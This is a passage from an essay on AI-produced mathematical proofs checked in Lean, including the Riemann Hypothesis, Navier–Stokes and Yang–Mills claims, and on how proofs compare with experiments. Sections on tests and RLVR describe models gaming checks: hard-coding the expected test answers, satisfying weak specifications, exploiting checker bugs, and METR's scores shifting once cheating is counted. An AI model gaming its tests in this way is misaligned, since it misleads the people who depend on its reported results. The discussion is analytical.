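Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Torres reports that Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) says that the widely reported length of a written version, more than 250,000 pages, was a joke for which Alpöge has since apologised.

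Rubinstein has begun a readable account for the original hypothesis, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His draft of November 22nd is 265 pages long and far from complete. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from the upper limit on the sum over primes, but reduces that limit to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers who want to know why those hypotheses are true still have to read the Lean code.

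On November 25th, however, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. (A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.) According to Rubinstein, Lean's own kernel and all the independent ones had accepted the short version by the next day. This is another advantage of a mechanical checker, because if an ordinary proof were cut so drastically, referees would have to read it from the beginning as a new argument.

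For comparison, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded its prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". On December 4th, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and accepted that the proof had passed formal verification. But it said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and that the prize rules concern both correctness and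 the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or a similar outlet, at least two years have since passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted the result. By early December, no journal had published a complete readable proof, so an award is unlikely before the end of 2028.

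## What a formal check leaves unchecked

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Lean can't do that because it has access only to the code, not to what people meant by it.

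### Statements that mean something else

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Its designers still had to give 3 − 5 some value, and they chose 0. Subtraction on natural numbers therefore stops at zero, which makes the following obvious-looking statement false:

n - 1 + 1 = n

It holds at n = 5, since 4 + 1 = 5. At n = 0, however, 0 - 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Lean will accept the statement only if we add the assumption that n is at least 1:

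```
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) : n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

This mistake does little harm, because we find out about it when the proof fails. But the same convention can make a worthless statement true. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have, and a programmer expresses this as "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero":

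```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le (balance - withdrawal)
```

Lean accepts this at once, since every natural number is at least zero. The theorem holds even when a customer with £10 withdraws £1,000. The programmer should have written `withdrawal ≤ balance`, which nobody can prove unless the software refuses withdrawals that exceed the balance.

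Lean's main library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient but surprising. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, told The Indian Express that such systems can prove "junk" theorems, so passing the check doesn't make a theorem significant. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both below 5 and above 7, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof.

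Trying a few cases catches many of these errors. Anyone who put 10 and 1,000 into the bank's theorem would see the problem. Mathematicians can also prove familiar facts about a new definition to see whether it behaves as they expect. Experts had already examined the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean's shared library, but new research often needs definitions that nobody has examined.

Even a carefully written statement can allow an answer that people weren't looking for. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that one of the company's systems had solved another of the Clay institute's prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement lists four options, and settling any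 one of them wins the prize. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), OpenAI's result concerns the two in which an outside force may push the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, wrote that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a flow can break down with no outside force, which is closer to what many mathematicians had wanted to know.

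### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published its solution both as a paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that their arguments differ, so a reader can't assume that the code verifies the paper.

People use "autoformalisation" to refer to two different tasks. In the first, an AI system receives a correctly stated theorem and a written proof, and has to produce some Lean proof of the theorem. In the second, it has to translate the whole text faithfully, including the definitions, intermediate results and reasoning. Lean can check whether an AI system has succeeded at the first task but not at the second.

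The team demonstrated the difference with a school-level theorem, which says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a working proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof was correct, but it did not confirm the written proof.

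In OpenAI's work, the first mismatch concerns a lemma about how smooth the solution of a certain equation is. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs to control m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker result. The difference comes from two infinite sums over a grid of whole-number points k:

paper: sum of 1 / (1 + |k|)³

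Lean: sum of 1 / (1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴

The terms of the second sum shrink faster but require one more derivative. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's stronger claim may well be true, but Lean has not checked it.

The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical, the paper bounds a quantity involving the difference in their pressures. The paper's bound depends on how large the difference between their velocities is. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the code reaches it by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

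Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. ChatGPT found each mismatch in about three minutes, though the researchers had told it which passage they suspected.

An AI system writes a Lean proof with the paper as a guide and revises it until Lean accepts it, but no step compares the result with the paper. If the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the paper. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the translation and compare it with the paper.

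According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company also said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and his team does not claim that the paper is wrong. If there are two proofs, only the one in code has been verified, and referees must check the one in prose like any other paper.

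Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve in every case. The result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate. Human referees have to deal with the same ambiguities. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true just needs to get the statement and its definitions right, which is usually far less work than translating a 166-page paper.

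### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6th 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them the next day. The Indian Express reports that one contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. The mathematician Melissa Lee says in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI amended several others because of mistakes that invalidated their results.

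OpenAI's repository listed Lean proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%. (Some critics put the figure at 162 papers, perhaps from an earlier count or a different counting method.) The other 419 relied entirely on human readers to check them. Even when the main result has a Lean proof, the accompanying manuscript can still contain sign errors, as the factorisation example shows.

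Reading the 719 manuscripts is slow. Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list, but thought the paper was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. At an optimistic one week per manuscript, a single referee would need almost 14 years to read them all. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

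### Tests sample what a program does

Most software has only tests and no formal proof. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests ask about 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. A programmer who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year will pass all four tests. The function will then be wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. This function also passes:

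```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2024, 2028)
```

It contains no rule about leap years, only the answers to the tests.

Tests can still provide good evidence if they are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. A program that fails on 1% of those inputs has only a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this calculation assumes that whoever wrote the program did not know the tests, and programmers usually choose tests by hand rather than at random.

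Searching through many attempts makes a small weakness in the tests much more serious. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, only one of which is right, and the tests let through 1% of the wrong ones. About ten wrong programs then pass along with the right one, so only about one in eleven accepted programs is right.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, which AI companies used for years to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems because models failed them, so the proportion is probably lower among the rest. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training,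 so a high score could partly reflect remembered answers. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

### Rewarding a model for passing the test

A flawed test misleads people who read the score. In RLVR, where the test results are the rewards, it also changes the model.

In the earlier example, the checker accepts two of eight attempts. If one of those two solves the problem and the other contains a list of the expected answers, both receive a score of +1.73. The algorithm makes both more likely, because the reward doesn't depend on how a program passed. If the list of answers is easier to produce than a real solution, it will turn up more often in later attempts and receive more of the reward. Training can then make the model worse at the task even as it passes the tests more often.

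A formal proof closes one of these gaps because it covers every input. But a model can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Cheating of this kind makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The lower figure is more informative for someone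 who wants the work done, but if nobody noticed the cheating, a training algorithm would reward something closer to the higher one.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think formal checking is the wrong goal for mathematics. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's manuscripts and raises three objections, about the specification, the checker and the usefulness of the result.

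Their objection about specifications draws on *Proofs and Refutations*, a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Euler's formula says that for any solid with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so Euler's formula gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler assumed that such shapes didn't count, but he lacked the concepts to rule them out. Mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples and argument to find a definition of a polyhedron for which the formula holds. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that a proof checker leaves out the most important part of the work because it starts from a fixed definition.

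DeMillo and Lipton are right that finding a good definition is creative work that Lean doesn't do. But Lean can help people discover that a definition is bad. If somebody had written Euler's formula in Lean with a definition that allowed hollow cubes, no proof would have succeeded, and looking for the reason might have led them to the hollow cube. They also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, repeated changes to the definitions will never end in a clean result. The Riemann Hypothesis proof, which passed every check in November, is hard to reconcile with this prediction.

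The second objection is that a proof checker is itself a program, so it also has to be checked. The programs it runs on could be faulty too. DeMillo and Lipton cite a series of bugs found in Lean in 2026. In one case, they report, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.) Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also missed the error.

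They overstate how much we have to trust. Their list includes the language model that wrote the proof, but whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. We still have to trust the kernel, the software and hardware it runs on, and the definitions in the theorem's statement. Checking the proof with several independent kernels reduces the risk from a fault in any one of them. If three kernels each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all three accepted it would be one in a billion. The Collatz case shows that faults are sometimes related, which makes the chance much higher. A kernel with its own formal proof of correctness, such as the one that checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, gives some protection against shared mistakes.

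Large-scale search makes it more likely that a proof will exploit a bug in the kernel, a risk that DeMillo and Lipton are right to emphasise. Suppose one attempt in ten million exploits such a bug. A person writing proofs by hand would almost certainly never find it, but a system that makes ten million attempts has a 63% chance of doing so. If the false result entered a shared library, people could use it to prove anything. This is the same problem as rewarded cheating, except that the flaw is in the checker instead of the specification.

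However, errors in a formal library are easier to repair than errors in journals. Once programmers fix a bug in the kernel, they can recheck every stored proof and see which ones fail, whereas nobody can referee the whole mathematical literature again. The alternative to trusting a kernel is trusting human referees, who may also miss a faulty step in a long proof.

The third objection is that a proof nobody can read may be of little use, even if the statement and the checker are both perfect. DeMillo and Lipton say that such a proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. In their view, a proof is valuable because other people can apply its techniques elsewhere.

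Knowing only that a statement is true can still be useful. Gary Miller's 1976 method for deciding whether a number is prime is guaranteed to be fast and correct if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. Someone who uses the method needs to know that the hypothesis holds, but not why. Similarly, the proof for the Lean version of zlib benefits anyone who stores files with it, even if nobody reads the proof. The objection is much stronger for pure mathematics, where people often want to know why a theorem is true and what else its proof can be used for.

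### Understanding, and which problems to solve

In the past, a mathematician could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced people usually taught them something. Lean can check a proof without anyone following its reasoning. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, although mathematicians believed it was correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

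In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman compares Lean to a sceptic who refuses to believe any step until the prover justifies it. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a demanding standard, since most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, but it describes well what a student gains from working through a proof. Unlike Lean, a human sceptic can also ask why an assumption is necessary or whether the method would work on a different problem.

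Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a correct proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a correct proof of a famous conjecture. Training a system only on Lean's results doesn't steer it toward important problems, so people have to choose them. They have mostly chosen open problems that mathematicians already considered important, which makes for impressive announcements but may not be the best way to advance mathematics.

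Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial results often teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and he fears that fast automated solutions will discourage people from exploring. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a related complaint in an open letter in September. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that the AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

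DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can explain it and answer questions from the audience. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands the proof and whether other mathematicians care about it, though it would not reliably find mistakes in a long proof.

Scientists also need a result to describe the world. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times notes that many physicists consider the question of little relevance, because the theory's predictions already match their measurements. The Navier–Stokes result, by contrast, shows that a fluid can break down according to the equations, but the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while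 real water consists of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. Lean can check what follows from the equations, but researchers have to measure real water to learn how closely it obeys them.

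## What an experiment can and cannot settle

The contrast between working out what the equations of a fluid imply and measuring real water is old. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. The claim that three times five equals half of thirty is a relation of ideas. We can establish it by thinking, and denying it leads to a contradiction. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is a matter of fact. We have to rely on experience to support it, because we can deny it without contradiction and so can't rule out the denial by reasoning alone.

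Lean checks relations of ideas, while an experiment tests a matter of fact. Suppose researchers run a trial with about 300 patients in each of two groups to test whether a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%.

| | Checking a proof in Lean | Running the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Close to zero, unless the kernel has a bug | 5% of useless drugs pass; 20% of drugs this good fail |
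| Cost | Computer time | 600 patients, with staff and follow-up |
| Delay | Minutes, even for the Riemann Hypothesis proof | Months or years |
| Repeatability | Anyone can run exactly the same check | A new trial needs new patients and gives a somewhat different result |
| Harm | None | Side effects, and one group misses the better treatment |
| Range of conclusion | Every case the theorem covers | Patients and conditions like those in the trial |

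The rows of the table depend on each other. A useless drug sometimes appears to work because the patients who received it happened to be healthier. Researchers can make this less common by demanding a bigger difference between the groups, but then they need more patients to avoid missing a real improvement. Cutting the rate of false acceptances from 5% to 0.1% takes about 760 patients in each group instead of 300. Detecting an improvement half as large, at the original error rates, takes about 1,200. Lowering the error rate therefore takes more money and time and exposes more people to the drug, whereas using a proof checker involves no such tradeoff.

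The trial has one advantage over Lean, which can check only the code it is given. The trial may reveal a side effect nobody had thought of, because the patients' bodies respond to the drug whether or not the researchers understand how.

### One true hypothesis in a thousand

An error rate of 5% sounds low, but how much harm it does depends on how rare the right answers are. Suppose a language model proposes 2,000 molecules that might block a certain enzyme, and only one proposal in a thousand is right. A laboratory test detects 80% of the molecules that work and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. The laboratory tests every molecule once, then retests whatever passes:

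| | Molecules that work | Molecules that don't | Chance that a given molecule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| After one pass | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.6% |
| After two passes | 1.28 | 5.0 | 20% |
| After three passes | 1.02 | 0.25 | 80% |
| After four passes | 0.82 | 0.01 | 98.5% |

These are averages over many such searches. About 101 molecules pass the first test, and fewer than two of them work. A proof checker makes a generator usable even if it is right only once in a thousand attempts, but after the first round of this test, more than 98% of the molecules that pass don't work.

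Odds make the pattern easier to see. The odds that a molecule works start at 1 to 999, and each independent pass multiplies them by the same number:

0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

So the odds that a molecule works become 16 to 999 after one pass, 256 to 999 after two, 4,096 to 999 after three and 65,536 to 999 after four. The retests add little work, since the laboratory runs 2,000 tests in the first round but only about 102, 6 and 1 in the next three. But a molecule that works has only a 41% chance of passing four times in a row (0.8⁴), so a laboratory that discards every molecule that fails once will usually lose more than half of the ones that work. It does better to count a failure as evidence against the molecule. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, so a molecule with three passes and one failure still has a 46% chance of working.

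A more accurate test would help, but it would have to be far more accurate. For half of the molecules that pass the first round to be good, the test could wrongly accept only about 0.08% of the bad ones. The alternative is to propose better molecules. If one proposed molecule in ten works instead of one in a thousand, a molecule that passes a single test has a 64% chance of working. Starting with better proposals raises the odds nearly as much as passing two tests would. Language models that can predict experimental results may therefore help choose what to test, even where nobody would trust their predictions without a test.

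### When the tests share an error

Multiplying by 16 each time is correct only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the detector measures light, and 2% of the useless molecules glow at the wavelength it uses. These pass every time. The other useless molecules pass by chance about 3% of the time, so the overall false acceptance rate is still 5%, and the first round looks the same.

After four passes, about 40 glowing molecules remain, along with an average of 0.8 working ones. The chance that a surviving molecule works is therefore about 2%, not 98.5%. This chance peaks at 3% after two passes, and further passes lower it because they can remove working molecules but never glowing ones.

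This happened to physicists in 2011, when the OPERA team timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under an Italian mountain. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had timed some 16,000 of them, far too many for chance to explain the difference. It then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and got the same result. But both measurements used the same timing system, in which a loose fibre-optic connector was delaying a signal. In 2012 ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, found that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, within its margin of error.

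The remedy is to vary the method. A laboratory could measure how much of the enzyme's product forms by weighing the molecules instead of using light, so the glow would not affect the result. But the laboratory still has to guess which errors its methods might share, and often nobody has thought of the error they do share.

### What a failed prediction refutes

OPERA's result appeared to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity, yet few physicists gave the theory up. They reasoned that a prediction never comes from a theory alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later extended it to all knowledge. The Duhem–Quine thesis, as philosophers now call it, is that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together:

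if the theory, the background assumptions and the instruments are all right, we will see X

we do not see X

so at least one of them is wrong

Astronomers in the 1840s had this problem with Uranus, which was drifting away from the path they had calculated. The calculation relied on Newton's law of gravity and on a list of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept the law, added an unknown planet to the list, and worked out where it would have to be. In 1846 astronomers at the Berlin observatory found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given.

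Le Verrier also proposed an undiscovered planet to explain Mercury's drift. Astronomers named it Vulcan, and several people reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's law was wrong. The error was in a background assumption for Uranus, in the theory for Mercury and in the instrument at OPERA. The failed prediction alone didn't show where the error was in any of these cases.

Some choices are still more reasonable than others. An astronomer in 1845 might have been 99% sure of Newton's law and 90% sure that the list of planets was complete. If the drift of Uranus meant that at least one of these beliefs was wrong, the chance that the law was wrong would rise from 1% to 9%, and the chance that a planet was missing from 10% to 92%, so he should look for a planet first. The same reasoning made it sensible to guess that Vulcan existed, and only further observations could show that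 the guess was wrong.

When Lean rejects a proof, it identifies the step that failed, though the theorem may still be true. A failed experiment doesn't show whether the hypothesis was wrong or something else was, such as a reagent that had gone off. If a training algorithm scored every failed experiment as zero, it would make the model less likely to propose good hypotheses whose tests had failed for unrelated reasons.

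### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that science could nevertheless rely on refutation to test general laws. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan proves the law false. Popper concluded that scientists should propose bold theories, try hard to refute them, and keep each one until it is refuted.

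One black swan does refute the claim that all swans are white, but this logic applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Somebody has to accept that the bird is a swan and that nobody has painted it. Duhem's problem, that a test also depends on background assumptions, therefore affects refutation as well. For several months, OPERA's neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light, but the measurement was wrong.

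Many scientific claims are also about probabilities, and no result strictly contradicts those. If the claim is that the burner on the gas stove lights nine times in ten, ten failures in a row are very unlikely but possible. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. Any such agreement brings back an error rate, because a true claim will sometimes produce an improbable result. In the enzyme test, a failure divides the odds by about 5 while a pass multiplies them by 16, so a pass is the stronger evidence.

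The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists, which include much of what people want from science. One success can show that some drug cures a disease, but a thousand failures can't show that none does, because other drugs remain untested.

Popper's account is weakest on the practical use of science. He held that surviving severe tests does not make a theory more likely to be right about the next case. That is hard for anyone choosing between a bridge built on well-tested principles and one built on untested principles to accept. But Popper was right that passing some tests counts for much more than passing others. A test is worth passing if a false theory would probably fail it, which is what the number 16 measures.

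### Yang–Mills theory before and after a proof

Physicists relied on Yang–Mills theory for half a century without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. The physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists apply it through well-tested approximations and simulations. Its predictions match measurements to a "staggering degree of accuracy", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

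Mathematicians wanted to know whether the theory exists, meaning whether any object satisfies all its requirements exactly and at once. A clear description doesn't guarantee that. "The largest prime number" is a clear description, but there is no such number. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem that the version of the theory describing the strong nuclear force has had numerous experimental successes, but that nobody had a mathematically complete example of any such theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Mathematicians had constructed comparable but simpler theories in two and three dimensions.

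To win the prize, somebody must prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that disturbing empty space takes at least a certain amount of energy, greater than zero. Physicists need the gap to explain why the strong force acts only over short distances. Computer simulations and experiments strongly suggest that the gap exists, but Jaffe and Witten knew of no convincing derivation, even by physicists' looser standards.

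On October 26th 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. According to the announcement, which Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the written proof dates from September 9th and the Lean version was completed on October 16th. In early November only OpenAI and a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross could read either version. The committee wanted to check the work before its release. Its members explained on November 3rd, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones.

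On November 10th the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. It continued to withhold the 1,147-page written proof, which its members publicly said they did "not claim to fully understand". On November 25th, after much criticism, it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues write that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the code was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

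Woit doesn't think this is enough. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026), he quotes a passage in which Jaffe and Witten exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless further work establishes the properties of the result. A compactness argument can prove that something exists without establishing much else about it. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some number, but we can't work out which number from this general fact alone. Woit says OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. The committee's statement of November 25th does not mention the exclusion, although Jaffe is a member. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone".

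As of late November, a formal proof has passed its checks, but whether its theorem amounts to the existence half of the prize problem is disputed. The mass gap remains unproved. Witten told Mint that the existence proof was unlikely to change how physicists work. We should expect this if their confidence never depended on such a proof. Measurements had tested the approximations directly, and the approximations would have kept predicting well even if mathematicians had found that no exact theory lay behind them. A proof might matter more in what 4gravitons describes as a controversial corner case, where no measurement is available and sceptics doubt the usual shortcuts.

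A theory can also exist mathematically and still be false of the world, and one of OpenAI's would be an example if its proof is right. OpenAI claims to have rigorously proved that a theory combining the three forces exists. The theory is based on a symmetry called SU(5), and OpenAI describes it as a completion of the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the construction leaves out the Higgs field, which gives particles their masses. He also points out that such a theory disagrees with experiment even with that field. The simplest SU(5) theory predicts that protons decay much faster than experiments allow.

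### A difference of kind or of degree

Some experiments are quick, cheap and reliable. Testing whether a key opens a door takes a second, harms nobody and gives the same result for anyone who tries. DNA sequencing can be almost as reliable. If a sequencing machine misreads one letter in a thousand, a laboratory can read each position 30 times and take the majority, which removes nearly all random errors. As with the glowing molecules, repetition doesn't remove errors that the machine makes in the same way every time it reads a particular stretch.

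Some formal questions, on the other hand, have only noisy tests, or tests that no one can finish. Whether a number is prime is a question about relations of ideas, but for very large numbers programs often use a noisy, randomized test, which Michael Rabin adapted from Gary Miller's method. A number that isn't prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion tries. Repetition works here because the program makes fresh random choices in every round, which makes the rounds independent. That independence is hard to achieve in a laboratory.

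The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but the game has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many for any computer to search. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, largely because the strongest programs usually draw with each other. But those games are only a sample, and samples can mislead. For example, mathematicians once compared the number of primes below x with a standard estimate, and the estimate was too high in every case they checked. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. The first exception is probably near 10³¹⁶, far too large to find by counting primes.

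Even a proof check depends on matters of fact, such as whether the computer worked properly. Hume remarked that a mathematician becomes more confident of a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve, so in practice even this knowledge comes down to probability. Running independent kernels on the same proof guards against error in the same way as changing the method in a laboratory. Quine went further and denied any sharp line between the two kinds of statement. In his view, people could in principle revise even logic if enough experience counted against it.

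Error rate, cost, delay, repeatability and harm are all matters of degree, and some experiments beat some formal checks on all five. Experiments and proofs also differ in the range of their conclusions: a short proof can cover infinitely many numbers, while an experiment covers only the cases that somebody measured. Applying an experiment's result to another case means assuming that the new case is similar in the ways that matter, as when someone expects a key that worked this morning to work again, which it won't if the lock has been changed.

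For someone searching for answers or training a model, how often a test is wrong matters more than whether it is exact. A test that is wrong once in a trillion times is as good as exact for nearly any purpose. But when good answers are rare, a test that wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty will accept far more bad answers than good ones. This applies to questions about prime numbers as well as questions about proteins.

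## Laboratories and simulators as checkers

Lean can reject a bad proof with very little computation. Rejecting a bad answer about a protein or a crystal requires a laboratory experiment, or a simulation in its place.

### The loop between model and laboratory

The loop works much like a search with Lean. A language model proposes an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and software turns the raw measurements into a result, which goes into the prompt for the next proposal. The protein-testing company behind the newsletter adaptyvbio divides the work in biology into three layers: a general model that plans the campaign, specialist models that design the molecules, and an automated laboratory that measures them.

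OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a loop of this kind in February 2026. GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells. A program first rejected any recipe Ginkgo's robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the rest and measured how much of a test protein each one produced. Over six rounds they tried about 36,000 recipes, and the protein's cost per gram fell to 40% below the previous best. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocol.

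GPT-5 took three rounds over two months to beat the earlier result, so each round lasted about three weeks. A round could include thousands of recipes because the reactions are tiny and run side by side, but GPT-5 still couldn't use the results to plan the next round until the current one finished.

Time and expense are easier to compare when the experiments run on computers. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to how developers train other language models. Each experiment trained a small model from scratch with the proposed change and measured whether the change reduced its loss on unseen text. The 300 experiments took 510 hours and cost about $60,000, or 1.7 hours and $200 each. The later rounds had about 35 experiments each, so at those rates a round took two and a half days and cost $7,000. In that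 time, a single processor running Lean could check more than 200,000 short proofs if each took one second.

RLVR requires checking every attempt the model learns from. Lin and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training run would involve 25,600 proposals, and that testing them all would cost over $16 million. That figure assumes unusually long experiments, but even at $200 each, the total would still be about $5 million. By comparison, Lean could check 25,600 short proofs in about seven hours.

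### A-Lab and the misread powders

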